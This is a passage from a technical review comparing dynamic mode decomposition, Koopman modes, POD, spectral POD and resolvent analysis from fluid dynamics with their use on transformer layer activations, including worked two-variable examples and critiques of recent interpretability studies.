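DMD can fail in another way when the flow moves from one kind of behaviour to another, as the cylinder wake does when shedding begins. The Stuart–Landau equation is a standard model of this transition. After rescaling, the amplitude R obeys

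dR/dT = R − R³

Near R = 0 the amplitude grows like e^T, and near R = 1 its distance from 1 shrinks like e^(−2T). Page and Kerswell derive a Koopman expansion around each of these two states. The first has growth rates of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the second has 0, −2, −4 and so on. The first converges only below R = 1/√2, about 0.71, and the second only above it. At R = 0.5, for example, the second series begins 1 − 1.5 + 3.4 − 8.4, and its terms keep growing instead of summing to 0.5.

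DMD can recover either expansion, but only from a time window that doesn't include the crossover. Page and Kerswell find the same in simulations of plane Couette flow, the flow between two sliding plates, where there are more than two such states. They also cite Shervin Bagheri's earlier study of the cylinder wake, in which his theory agreed with DMD only if the window didn't reach too far back into the growth phase. The underlying obstacle is that no finite closed list of functions can include the state itself when a nonlinear system has more than one steady state.

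### One linear map for all layers

These failures are a reason to be careful when fitting directions across layers. A transformer's layers have different weights, so a run through the network may well pass through several regimes, and pooling all the layers means using the longest possible window.

Kayal and Dashti do this for 57 school, college and professional subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They fit one linear map per subject to the transitions between all layers, and each map keeps 100 dimensions. Their seven models are four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. To measure the error, they use the map to predict the next layer's state from the true state at the current layer, then divide the length of the error by the length of the true next state. This relative error averages 0.184 for Qwen2.5-3B.

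The error varies a lot with depth:

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embedding to first layer | −0.04 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.35 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.48 |
| Layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Last layer | 0.73 |

The other six models show a similar pattern, with a nearly linear interior and much worse predictions at the two ends. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the network's nonlinearity is concentrated where it takes in the words and where it prepares its output.

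The figure of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds. "Variance explained" means one minus the squared relative error, without subtracting the average state, so 0.99 corresponds to an error of about 10%. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a rule that assumes no change is already fairly accurate. On the five subjects where Kayal and Dashti test this rule, its error is 0.245, which would count as 94% of variance explained if it were the same at every layer. DMD's error is 0.190, which is 22% lower, so by this rough measure DMD still misses more than three quarters of the size of the change.

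In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found a similar result using a different method. The relationship between the states at neighbouring layers was almost perfectly linear, with a similarity score of 0.99. It became less linear when they removed the part of the state that the residual stream carries forward unchanged, which they attribute to how little each layer adds.

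Kayal and Dashti also try kernel DMD, a form of extended DMD in which a kernel function stands in for a very large list of nonlinear functions. Its best error is 0.64, more than three times that of the linear map, and many of the kernel's settings give errors above 1, which is worse than predicting a vector of zeros. Kayal and Dashti take the kernel's higher error as evidence that a linear map is sufficient. It seems more likely that this kernel suits the data badly, and a better choice of functions might still help.

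### Do the modes identify a topic?

In the second half of their work, Kayal and Dashti use the maps to compare subjects. For each subject, they take the 50 modes that contribute most to the recorded states and treat the subspace those modes span as a fingerprint. The distance between two fingerprints depends on the angles between the subspaces.

The fingerprints are reproducible. Kayal and Dashti split each subject's 100 prompts in half and fitted each half separately. The closest match for the first half was the same subject's second half 97% of the time, against 2% by chance. A subject's nearest neighbour was in the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. Some of the exceptions involve machine learning, which is among the nearest neighbours of econometrics, computer security and college computer science. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model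 may apply a shared kind of quantitative reasoning to these subjects.

However, they state two limits on what we can conclude. They don't compare the fingerprints with static ones, such as the leading principal components of each subject's states. They also don't intervene on the modes, so we don't know whether the model relies on them.

The missing static comparison matters because their own results suggest that the dynamics may contribute little. They vary the number of modes from 1 to 100. With all 100, the fingerprint is the whole subspace that the fitted map can reach, so it no longer matters how the eigenvectors divide that subspace into modes. Yet 72% of neighbours are still in the same category. The map produces this subspace from the subject's 100 largest directions of activation, and since states change little between layers, it is probably close to the span of those directions.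 A static fingerprint might therefore work just as well.

### A separate map for each layer

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, test whether pooling the layers is justified. They follow a single token position through the network and treat what attention brings in from other tokens as an external input u. Their dictionary Ψ combines principal directions of the activations with random nonlinear functions, and they fit

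Ψ(x_(l+1)) ≈ AΨ(x_l) + Bu_l

Extended DMD "with control" is the usual name for this. It partly deals with the problem that one token's vector is an incomplete snapshot.

Their measure of closure is the invariance residual, the size of the prediction error divided by the size of the values to predict. It is zero if the dictionary is closed. Dhor and Chen compute it on held-out data for one map shared by all layers and for a separate map at each layer:

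| Model | One pooled map | One map per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.433 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.417 | 0.326 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.291 | 0.244 |

The pooled residual is 65% higher than the per-layer one on GPT-2 small, 28% higher on Gemma and 19% higher on Qwen3. (Dhor and Chen give 39%, 22% and 16% because they divide the difference by the pooled residual.) The eigenvalues also differ 3 to 12 times as much between neighbouring layers, depending on the model, as between two halves of the data at the same layer. A pooled map's eigenvalues therefore result partly from averaging over layers.

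These numbers and the 0.99 for the interior layers can both be correct. Kayal and Dashti measure error in the original coordinates, where a few directions with large values can dominate the score. Dhor and Chen whiten their dictionary, so an error in a weak direction counts as much as one in a strong direction. A pooled map can predict most of the length of the next state and still get many of its weaker components wrong. The whitened measure seems more relevant for finding features, since a feature can be useful to the model without having much variance. Kayal and Dashti suggest fitting separate maps to blocks of layers as a next step.

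Fitting a separate map for each layer makes it harder to follow a mode through the network. In a flow, the same A applies at every step, so we can predict ten steps ahead by raising A to the tenth power. With a different map at each layer, we have to multiply ten different matrices, and their eigenvectors generally don't match. An eigenvalue at layer 6 then describes only the change from layer 6 to layer 7, and a mode that grows there may shrink in the next layer.

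The eigenvalues also depend on how attention is treated. Attention's output depends partly on the token's own state, so it isn't truly external. Dhor and Chen therefore repeat the fit after removing the part of u that Ψ(x) predicts. This shifts the eigenvalues by 5 to 9 times as much as they differ between two halves of the data. Both fits are legitimate. The first describes how the state would evolve if attention's output stayed fixed, while the second includes the predictable part of attention in the state's own dynamics. An eigenvalue is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which fit produced it. Dhor and Chen prove that the eigenvalues converge as the sample grows, but the proof assumes an exactly closed dictionary.

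### Does an eigenvalue match something we can measure?

One way to test a fitted eigenvalue is to compare it with a known growth rate. Activation vectors get longer with depth, and Dhor and Chen check if the fit reflects this. They add one function to the dictionary, the logarithm of the vector's length, and look at the largest eigenvalue above 1:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Measured growth per layer |
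|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

The values in each pair agree to within 3%, and the models rank in the same order on both measures. Dhor and Chen regard this as a prediction that could have failed. This agreement is probably the clearest case so far of a DMD eigenvalue in a language model matching an independent measurement.

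The evidence is weaker if we consider only the growth, the part above 1. For Gemma, the eigenvalue implies growth of 10.7% per layer, while the measured growth is 7.7%. The match may also come from the principal directions in the dictionary, whose coefficients grow with the vector, rather than from the logarithm. If a vector's length is multiplied by 1.1 at every layer, length is a function with eigenvalue 1.1, but its logarithm increases by a constant amount, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. Comparing the largest eigenvalue before and after adding the logarithm would help settle this.

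Some researchers remove the growth instead. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies DMD over depth to networks that treat patches of an image as tokens. It scales every state to unit length, then fits a separate map to each of three groups of tokens: the image patches, the token that summarises the whole image, and some extra "register" tokens. The maps describe how the state's direction changes from layer to layer. Scaling the states prevents the last few layers from dominating the fit, but it also means we can't read an eigenvalue's absolute value as growth in the original activations.

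### Linear maps as replacements for layers

A linear map can be useful even if its modes aren't interpretable. If it predicts the output of several consecutive layers well enough, an engineer could replace those layers with it and save computation. In *Representing Neural Network Layers as Linear Operations via Koopman Operator Theory*, Aswani, Jabari and Shafique (2026) look for functions of a network's state in which its layers act linearly, and use DMD to fit the linear operation. According to Kayal and Dashti, Aswani and Jabari later tested whether a low-rank linear operator can replace several consecutive blocks in vision transformers.

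Replacing ten layers with the map is a stricter test than one-step prediction, because the map has to work from its own output and its errors can build up. In Kayal and Dashti's test, the map receives the true state at every layer, which prevents this.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, provide some of the interventions missing from the fingerprint work. They add vectors to the state of GPT-2-large at each layer in turn and record how far the final output shifts. A 32-dimensional linear model reproduces this pattern across layers almost perfectly on tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech. For a fixed number of dimensions, the agreement improves with model size across the GPT-2 family. They also use the linear model to plan interventions over several layers, which need smaller added vectors in the full network than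 standard schedules do.

This is better evidence than a high share of explained variance, because it concerns how the network responds when someone changes its state. But the linear models are accurate "within context", so the result doesn't show that one set of modes works for every text. A nonlinear system often responds almost linearly to small changes around one state, but its response around another state can be quite different.

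### DMD along a text

Researchers applied DMD to language before they applied it to the layers of language models. In 2019, Subhradeep Kayal and George Tsatsaronis used a version of it to turn the sequence of word vectors in a sentence into a single vector for the whole sentence. Mohamed Akrout, in *Representations Matter* (2023), applied DMD to sequences of sentences, each represented by an embedding (a vector that encodes a piece of text). Akrout compared passages from Wikipedia with passages generated by GPT-3 and linked hallucination to a mismatch in the number of modes, since the inaccurate passages had only a few modes and the Wikipedia text had more. The snapshots are embeddings of finished text, not GPT-3's internal activations, so the finding applies to the model's output and can't be used to identify a mechanism inside the model.

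Joshi and colleagues do use internal states, and they use the modes to estimate which input words matter. They take the k highest-ranked modes and give the token at position t the score

s_t = |⟨φ₁, h_t⟩| + … + |⟨φ_k, h_t⟩|

where h_t is the hidden state at that token. As well as plain DMD they try a higher-order version, which predicts each state from several preceding ones. That is a sensible change for language, since a word often depends on something much earlier than the word before it.

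The score uses the modes, but their eigenvalues affect it only where they influence the ranking. Computing the same sum with principal components would show whether fitting the order of the words has improved the directions. The higher-order version is also limited because it uses a number of earlier states fixed in advance, while attention can reach back a different distance for every word.

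## Do the directions with the most variance carry the computation?

Variance measures how far the state moves along a direction, not how much later states depend on that movement. A direction with little variance can still have large effects if the system amplifies small changes along it. Fluid dynamicists have studied this amplification closely because it helps explain why smooth flows become turbulent.

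### Growth without a growing mode

The traditional way to test whether a smooth flow is stable is to linearise the equations around it, which gives a linear rule for small disturbances, and then look for an eigenvalue whose mode grows. If every mode decays, the flow should be stable.

*Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues* (Trefethen et al., 1993) compares this test with experiments. The test works well for a fluid heated from below but fails for two standard flows between parallel plates. When pressure drives the fluid between fixed plates (plane Poiseuille flow), the test predicts instability above a Reynolds number of 5,772, but turbulence appears in the laboratory at about 1,000. When the plates slide past each other (plane Couette flow), the test predicts stability at every Reynolds number, but turbulence appears at about 350.

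Trefethen and colleagues argue that the second step is more at fault than the first. Researchers had usually blamed the first because they thought linearising left out too much. If the modes are at right angles, the squared size of a disturbance is the sum of the squared sizes of its modes, so the disturbance must shrink when all its modes do. If the modes are not at right angles, a small disturbance can consist of two large modes that nearly cancel. When one decays faster than the other, they no longer cancel as closely, and the disturbance grows for a while.

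A linear map A is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, which means it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. The maps for the heated fluid are normal, while those for the two plate flows are strongly non-normal.

The growth occurs because a weak vortex with its axis along the stream carries slow fluid into faster regions and fast fluid into slower ones, creating long streaks of unusually slow or fast fluid. In Couette flow at a Reynolds number of 350, a single disturbance can grow to about 12 times its initial amplitude before viscosity damps it. Steady forcing has a much larger effect because the responses accumulate. In Poiseuille flow at a Reynolds number of 5,000, where every mode still decays, steady forcing in the form of a vortex can produce a streak roughly 80,000 times as strong as the forcing.

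Linear growth of this kind eventually dies away, so it can't explain turbulence by itself. Trefethen and colleagues add a nonlinear term to a non-normal model with two variables. The term only rotates the state, without adding energy. In one example, disturbances that start with an amplitude below 0.00042 decay. Above that threshold, the rotation turns enough of the amplified disturbance back into the direction that the linear part amplifies, and the growth sustains itself. Doubling the model's Reynolds number makes the threshold eight times smaller. They conjecture that real flows become turbulent in a similar way, though real flows have many more directions, and disturbances in most of them aren't amplified.

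Trefethen (1999), who extends the analysis to pipe flow, credits four papers published between 1988 and 1993 with making this view prominent.

### A system with two variables

The same effect appears in a system small enough to solve by hand:

x₁′ = 0.9x₁ + 5x₂ + e₁

x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + e₂

The inputs e₁ and e₂ are independent random numbers with variance 1, drawn afresh at each step. The map A has rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.5). Once the system has settled, its covariance matrix Σ no longer changes from step to step, so it satisfies

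Σ = AΣAᵀ + I

This is a discrete Lyapunov equation. We can solve it one entry at a time, starting with x₂, which doesn't depend on x₁:

variance of x₂ = 1 / (1 − 0.5²) = 1.33

covariance = (0.5 × 5 × 1.33) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 6.06

variance of x₁ = (2 × 0.9 × 5 × 6.06 + 5² × 1.33 + 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 467.8

The second variable accounts for about 0.3% of the total variance. The leading principal direction lies within one degree of the x₁ axis and accounts for 99.7%, so an analyst who keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance would keep only that one.

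But nearly all the variance in x₁ comes from x₂, which has 0.3% of the total variance. If we clamp x₂ to zero at every step, the variance of x₁ falls by almost 99%, from about 468 to 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3.

If we start from (0, 1), a unit kick to x₂, and switch off the random input, x₁ takes the values 5, 7, 7.55, 7.42 and 6.99 over the next five steps, then decays slowly. x₂ halves at each step, so it is down to 0.125 when x₁ peaks, and a snapshot taken then would show almost no trace of the cause.

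The eigenvectors explain the growth. They are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.9, and (12.5, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. Both eigenvalues are below 1, so both modes decay. The kick is the difference between two large vectors:

(0, 1) = 12.5 × (1, 0) − (12.5, −1)

The first components of the two vectors cancel at the start. After three steps, the first vector has shrunk to 73% of its original length and the second to 12.5%, so their first components now sum to 9.11 − 1.56 = 7.55.

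A model built from the leading principal direction alone also fails to reproduce the process that generates the snapshots, even though that direction describes the snapshots very well. Projecting A onto it, as in Galerkin projection, gives a one-variable system with an eigenvalue of about 0.965. With random input of variance 1, the system's variance settles at about 14.5 instead of 468. A POD model of the cylinder wake similarly lacked the shift mode, though in that case the snapshots contained almost no movement along the missing mode.

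DMD fits A directly and would recover the map with enough clean data, but its modes don't point towards x₂ either. Both eigenvectors of A lie within five degrees of the x₁ axis. The principal direction with the least variance is nearly perpendicular to both, at 89 and 85 degrees.

The information about x₂ is in the left eigenvectors, which determine how much of each mode a given state contains. For the slow mode (eigenvalue 0.9), that amount is x₁ + 12.5x₂, so a unit of x₂ excites the mode 12.5 times as strongly as a unit of x₁. Balanced truncation accounts for this, and therefore gives x₂ much more weight than a ranking by variance does.

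### Eigenvalues that are easy to move

Non-normality also makes eigenvalues sensitive to small errors in the map. In the two-variable system, x₁ has no influence on x₂, so the lower-left entry of A is zero. Changing that entry to 0.01 raises the larger eigenvalue from 0.9 to exactly 1, and disturbances no longer die out. If the map were normal, no eigenvalue could move further than the size of the change, which here is 0.01.

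The ε-pseudospectrum shows this sensitivity. It is the set of all eigenvalues that A could have after a change of size at most ε. For a normal map, it consists of discs of radius ε around the eigenvalues, but for a non-normal map it can be far larger. Trefethen and colleagues report that at a Reynolds number of 5,000, random changes of size 0.001 make a reduced model of Poiseuille flow unstable about 90% of the time.

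Fluid dynamicists still use this tool. *Rotational covariance, continuous spectrum and non-modal growth* (Theofilis, 2026) applies it to shock layers, the thin regions where a gas changes abruptly at a shock wave. On the hot side of the shock, all four eigenvalues are stable at every Mach number in the study, but the larger contours of the pseudospectrum merge into a single region around them. Disturbances there grow temporarily even though every mode decays.

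This matters for maps fitted to activations, because the fit always contains some error. By the Bauer–Fike theorem, that error can move an eigenvalue by at most κ times the error's size. Here κ is the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the unit eigenvectors, which is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 when the eigenvectors are orthogonal and about 25 in the two-variable system.

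### Why the two sets of directions cannot match

Dhor and Chen prove a general version of the mismatch and call it a dissociation theorem. It applies to their lifted linear model of the layers, with attention's output as the input, and rests on these assumptions:

- All eigenvalues of A are less than 1 in absolute value.
- A has a full set of eigenvectors, and no two eigenvalues are equal.
- The inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated from one layer to the next.
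- Σ is the settled covariance of the lifted state, and no direction has zero variance.

If Σ has a set of orthogonal principal directions that are all eigenvectors of A, then A is normal. So when A is non-normal, at least one principal direction is not a Koopman mode.

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so we can choose its principal directions to be orthogonal unit vectors and put them in the columns of a matrix U. If each column is also an eigenvector of A, then AU = UΛ, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. Since U is unitary, A = UΛU*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Both AA* and A*A then equal U|Λ|²U*, so A is normal.

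This argument depends only on the symmetry of Σ. The assumptions about eigenvalues and white inputs ensure that a settled covariance exists, but the conclusion holds for any covariance matrix computed from recorded data. It therefore applies to real networks, even though they violate both assumptions. Some of Dhor and Chen's fitted eigenvalues are above 1, and attention's output falls mostly in a few directions, with an effective rank of 10.8 out of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B-Base.

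Climate scientists use principal directions, which they call empirical orthogonal functions, to summarise weather and ocean records, and they have known of a closely related result for decades. *An Introduction to Probability and Stochastic Processes*, a set of lecture slides, attributes to Gerald North (1984) the result that the principal directions coincide with the eigenvectors when a normal linear system is driven by noise that is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between them. For example, replacing the 5 in the two-variable system with 0 makes the covariance diagonal, with variances of 5.3 and 1.33, and the principal directions are the eigenvectors. Ranking the modes by variance then also ranks them by how slowly they decay.

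Even in a normal system, if the noise inputs to x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the covariance matrix is no longer diagonal and the principal directions rotate away from the modes. Inferring the dynamics from the principal directions is therefore risky in general. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues discuss the common practice of interpreting empirical orthogonal functions one at a time, and Ambaum cautions that these functions can't recover two patterns that overlap, like the two concepts 60 degrees apart in the earlier example.

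### How non-normal are the fitted maps?

Dhor and Chen report a κ of 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base. All are well above 1, so the theorem applies. But it would apply to almost any matrix estimated from noisy data, since almost any such matrix is at least slightly non-normal. We can't infer from the theorem alone how far apart the directions are.

Dhor and Chen study a family of maps that includes the two-variable system. Each map has rows (λ₁, c) and (0, λ₂). As c grows, both modes turn towards the first axis and the minor principal direction turns towards the second, so the angle between the minor direction and the nearest mode approaches 90 degrees. When the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 and κ is about 500, similar to the value for Qwen3, the angle is 89.7 degrees. Dhor and Chen take this as a sign that the mismatch in the fitted models is close to its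 maximum.

That conclusion is too strong to draw from κ. The family shows that a large mismatch can occur at this level of conditioning, not that it must, as Dhor and Chen acknowledge elsewhere. A high κ doesn't guarantee transient growth either. The map with rows (0.5, 0.1) and (0, 0.501) shrinks every vector at every step, yet its κ is about 200, only because its eigenvalues are nearly equal. Close eigenvalues may also be raising κ in the language models, where the smallest gaps between fitted eigenvalues are only about 0.003.

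The estimates also vary between fits. Dhor and Chen's convergence experiments, which use dictionaries of 32 functions, give κ values of 236.5, 130.0 and 53.2 for the same three models. Qwen3 has the highest κ in one set and the lowest in the other, so ranking models by these numbers would be unwise.

Non-normality, like the ranking by variance, depends on the choice of units. For example, recording x₂ in units 100 times smaller increases the angle between the two eigenvectors from about 5 to 83 degrees and makes the map almost normal. Dhor and Chen compute κ in whitened coordinates, where principal directions are barely defined, so κ doesn't directly describe the principal directions of the original activations.

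Clamping x₂ reduces the variance of x₁ by almost 99% in any units. This is a good reason to test directions by intervening on the model.

### Removing directions from GPT-2 small

Dhor and Chen run such a test on indirect-object identification, a task that interpretability researchers have studied in detail. Each prompt is a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Anna". They measure the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. It averages 3.23 over 4,096 prompts built from 15 templates.

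At layer 9, they remove the part of the activation that lies along a chosen set of directions and record how much of the logit difference disappears:

| Directions removed | Principal directions | Koopman modes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60% | 25% |
| 32 | 67% | 41% |

Random directions never removed more than 7%, whatever number was tried. The Koopman modes are therefore connected to the behaviour, but principal directions affect it more, even though Dhor and Chen picked the modes by their contribution to the logit difference.

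The modes also fail to isolate the attention heads that earlier research identified as responsible for the task. Some of these heads, the "name movers", copy the correct name to the output. Dhor and Chen looked for a set of modes that matched the directions the name movers write to, with a target alignment of 0.8. With 96 of the 128 modes, the alignment was only 0.26, about twice the 0.125 expected by chance.

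The ablation result may not show that the directions with the most variance carry the computation. Removing a high-variance direction usually changes the activation more than removing a low-variance one, and the comparison doesn't control for the size of the change. Removing the eight random directions also tends to change the activation less, since they span only about 1% of a 768-dimensional space. The prompts differ in little besides names and wording, so directions that vary across them may be unusually relevant to naming someone. On broader text, *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* found that removing the eight directions with the most variance barely changed the prediction loss.

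The Koopman modes are also at a disadvantage because they are vectors in the lifted space of dictionary functions, so Dhor and Chen need a second linear fit to translate them into directions in the residual stream. This fit has a median relative error of 0.231 on unseen states. That is accurate enough for the test to be informative, but some of the modes' weakness could come from the translation.

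### Predicting later layers

If principal directions describe what a layer contains, while Koopman modes describe what passes between layers, PCA's advantage should shrink as the layer being predicted gets further away. Dhor and Chen test this on GPT-2 small without removing anything from the model. They take the state at one layer, keep only its components along j directions, and fit a linear map from those components to the state k layers later. They use 8,192 prompts, six starting layers and values of j from 8 to 64.

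Predicting more layers ahead is harder, which could make any two methods look more alike. The errors are therefore rescaled so that 0 is the error of the best possible prediction from j numbers and 1 is the error of the prediction from random directions. On this scale, PCA's advantage over the Koopman modes is 0.48 one layer ahead and 0.12 nine layers ahead. The advantage falls steadily for each of the six starting layers, so combining them doesn't cause the decline. Without the rescaling, the Koopman error is 1.69 times the PCA error one layer ahead and 1.05 times nine layers ahead.

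The advantage did not reverse at any distance. The result is consistent with a layer's high-variance directions becoming less relevant in later layers, but it doesn't show that Koopman modes better describe what passes between layers. Dhor and Chen also tried removing directions at every layer from the starting one onwards, to stop their content from being carried forward. Removing 32 principal directions still had a larger effect than removing 32 modes (34% against 27%). They suggest that a 12-layer network may be too shallow for this kind of test to separate the two.

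PCA's lead is greatest one layer ahead, even though the modes come from a map fitted to exactly that step. The next state is mostly a copy of the present one, so directions that reconstruct the present state well also predict the next. The modes are eigenvectors of A, the directions that A only rescales, and nothing in that definition makes a small set of them good at prediction. The best j numbers for predicting a later state generally come from a singular value decomposition of the map weighted by the covariance of the states.

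The two-variable system shows why the better basis depends on the task. On its own, x₁ explains 93% of the variance in its next value, while x₂ explains 24%. Ten steps ahead, they explain 16% and 10%, and x₁ remains the better predictor however far ahead we forecast. An analyst who wants to forecast the system from a single reading should choose x₁, the high-variance variable, while one who wants to suppress the system's fluctuations should clamp x₂.

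## Can activations be separated by frequency or timescale?

A POD mode has one fixed shape, but its coefficient can vary at any speed, or at several speeds at once. POD makes the coefficients of different modes uncorrelated at the same instant but, as Towne and colleagues point out, not necessarily at different instants. One mode's coefficient may be closely related to another's a moment later, so a single mode doesn't necessarily follow one structure as it evolves.

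POD can mix timescales even in a simple case. Suppose the amount of u₁ in the earlier example, where the unit vectors u₁ and u₂ are 60 degrees apart, oscillates slowly and the amount of u₂ oscillates quickly, with equal variance. The POD modes are still proportional to u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂, and each coefficient contains equal parts of the slow and fast oscillations. If we first separate the recording by frequency, the slow part contains only multiples of u₁ and the fast part only multiples of u₂. POD on each part then returns the original vectors, even though they aren't orthogonal.

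### How SPOD works

Spectral POD (SPOD) carries out this separation at every frequency. It needs snapshots at equal time intervals Δt, with the average subtracted.

1. Cut the recording into blocks of N snapshots, which usually overlap.
2. Multiply each block by a window, a set of weights that fall towards zero at both ends. A Fourier transform treats the block as if it repeated forever, and without the window the jump from its end to its start would leak energy into other frequencies.
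3. Take the Fourier transform of each block in time. For each frequency, this gives one complex vector per block, which holds the size and phase of the oscillation in every measurement.
4. At each frequency f, place the vectors from all B blocks side by side in a matrix Q_f and form the cross-spectral matrix S_f = Q_f Q_f*/B (leaving out a constant factor).
5. Find the eigenvectors of S_f. These are the SPOD modes at that frequency, and the eigenvalues are their energies.

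Entry i, j of S_f is large when measurements i and j both oscillate at frequency f and keep the same phase difference from block to block. If the phase difference varies randomly between blocks, their contributions cancel. Sirovich's shortcut works here too and requires only the eigenvectors of a B × B matrix.

With a single block, S_f has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the mode is just that block's Fourier component. Towne and colleagues warn that the uncertainty of such an estimate is as large as the estimate itself, however long the recording. More blocks reduce the uncertainty. Longer blocks separate nearby frequencies better, because the spacing between frequencies is 1/(NΔt), but a recording of fixed length yields fewer of them.

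Towne and colleagues apply SPOD to a simulated turbulent jet at 0.4 times the speed of sound, using only the part of the flow that is symmetric about the jet's axis. They divide 10,000 snapshots into 78 overlapping blocks of 256. At a Strouhal number of 0.6 (frequency times nozzle diameter, divided by jet speed), the leading mode holds about 22% of the energy at that frequency, compared with 1.3% if all 78 modes held equal shares. This mode is a wavepacket, a train of waves that grows and then fades along the jet.

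Ordinary POD of the same snapshots is much less informative. The energies fall off slowly, and the first ten or so modes mostly describe motions too slow to matter for jet noise. Many later modes look like overlapping fragments of several wavepackets.

### From forcing to response

SPOD describes how a flow oscillates, but a recording of the flow doesn't show which disturbances drive it. Resolvent analysis works this out from the equations. Take a linear system with input e,

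x′ = Ax + e

and suppose that everything oscillates at an angle ω per step. Then x′ equals e^(iω)x, and solving for x gives

x = (e^(iω)I − A)⁻¹e

The matrix in front of e is the resolvent, R. Its singular value decomposition, R = UΣV*, pairs each forcing mode (a column of V) with the response mode it produces (the corresponding column of U). The singular value is the gain, the ratio of the response's amplitude to the forcing's. For a turbulent flow, A comes from linearising the equations around the average flow, and the remaining nonlinear terms are treated as forcing.

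For a steady input to the two-variable system from the previous section, ω is zero and the resolvent has rows (10, 100) and (0, 2). The largest gain is about 100. Its forcing mode lies within six degrees of the x₂ axis, and its response mode lies within two degrees of the x₁ axis. A single decomposition therefore identifies both the variable that moves most and the variable that drives it. For an input that changes sign at every step, the largest gain is only 1.9, so this system mainly amplifies slow inputs.

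### When the methods agree

If the forcing has the cross-spectral matrix F, the response has RFR*. White forcing is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between them, so F is the identity matrix and

S_f = RR* = UΣ²U*

The SPOD modes are then exactly the response modes, and their energies are the squared gains. Towne and colleagues check this on the Ginzburg–Landau equation, a simple model of flow instability. With white forcing, the first 12 SPOD modes nearly coincide with the first 12 response modes at the frequency of highest gain, but they no longer match when the forcing is correlated in space.

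Forcing in a real jet isn't white, yet the leading SPOD and resolvent modes are very similar at Strouhal numbers above about 0.3. One gain is far larger than the rest at these frequencies, so the flow responds similarly to many kinds of forcing. At a Strouhal number of 0.2, no gain is far larger than the rest, and the two modes differ. Dhor and Chen found that attention's output in a transformer is far from white. SPOD modes of activations would therefore depend partly on what attention brings in from other tokens, unless one gain dominated.

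Towne and colleagues also connect SPOD with DMD for statistically stationary flows, whose averages don't change over time. If the snapshots have zero average and are linearly independent, DMD gives the same modes as a Fourier transform, which neither grow nor decay. Running DMD on several blocks of snapshots gives a slightly different mode per block at each frequency. The modes at a given frequency have the same eigenvalue, so any weighted sum of them is also a DMD mode. SPOD modes are optimally averaged DMD modes in the sense that they are the uncorrelated sums that capture the most energy across all the blocks.

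This equivalence is unlikely to hold exactly for language models, because it requires a linear map that takes every snapshot to the next without error. Such a map usually exists for flow recordings, which have more measurements per snapshot than snapshots. It generally doesn't exist for a million activation vectors of 768 numbers each, so DMD returns an approximate best-fit map whose modes can grow or decay.

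### Recordings that change along the way

Fourier methods suit signals that behave the same way throughout a block, and wavelets are an alternative for signals that don't. *WNet* (2026) uses wavelets to mix information between tokens. Each wavelet coefficient covers only one stretch of the text at a particular scale, whereas a Fourier coefficient draws on all the tokens.

The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces each pair of neighbouring values with their average and their difference, up to a constant factor. It then repeats the operation on the averages, so the differences describe changes over 2, 4, 8 and more positions. Suppose a neuron switches from 1 to −1 halfway through a text of 512 tokens, perhaps because the topic changes. A Fourier transform spreads this switch over 128 frequencies, while the Haar transform represents it with a single nonzero coefficient. If the switch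 happens elsewhere, the Haar transform needs at most ten.

Multiscale POD filters the data into bands of scales and then runs POD within each band. Zeris adapts this approach to attention matrices. Another variant, which Towne and colleagues attribute to Sieber and co-authors, smooths the correlations between snapshots over a chosen stretch of time. It is ordinary POD when there is no smoothing and becomes a Fourier transform when the smoothing covers the whole recording.

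*Spectral Generative Flow Models* (2026) argues that wavelets suit turbulence and language because both have slow large-scale structure and bursts of fine detail. The comparison is plausible, but the paper uses it to justify a model design, and it is not a measurement of activations.

### Filtering BERT's activations

Token position is the natural axis for measuring frequency in a language model, because a text can provide hundreds or thousands of activation samples computed with the same weights.

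In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) applied this idea to BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once. They treated each neuron's activations over 512 tokens as a signal and wrote it as a sum of cosine waves. They kept one band of frequencies at a time and trained a classifier on the filtered activations.

| Band | Cosine indices | Tokens per cycle | Task for which this band works best |
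|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or more | Topic of a document |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Purpose of an utterance, such as an apology |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Part of speech |

The cycle lengths in the table come from the cosine formula, in which index k completes a cycle every 1,024/k tokens. Tamkin and colleagues give values a quarter as long, including 1–2 tokens for the high band, which can't be right because a wave sampled once per token needs at least two tokens per cycle. The correction doesn't change the order of the bands, but it means that the middle band, which they associate with sentences, covers stretches closer to a short paragraph.

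The low band predicted the topic considerably better than the unfiltered activations. However, every token in a document has the same topic label, and index 0 is the neuron's average over the document. Much of the gain may come from pooling evidence across 512 tokens, which would help even if BERT did not use slow variation.

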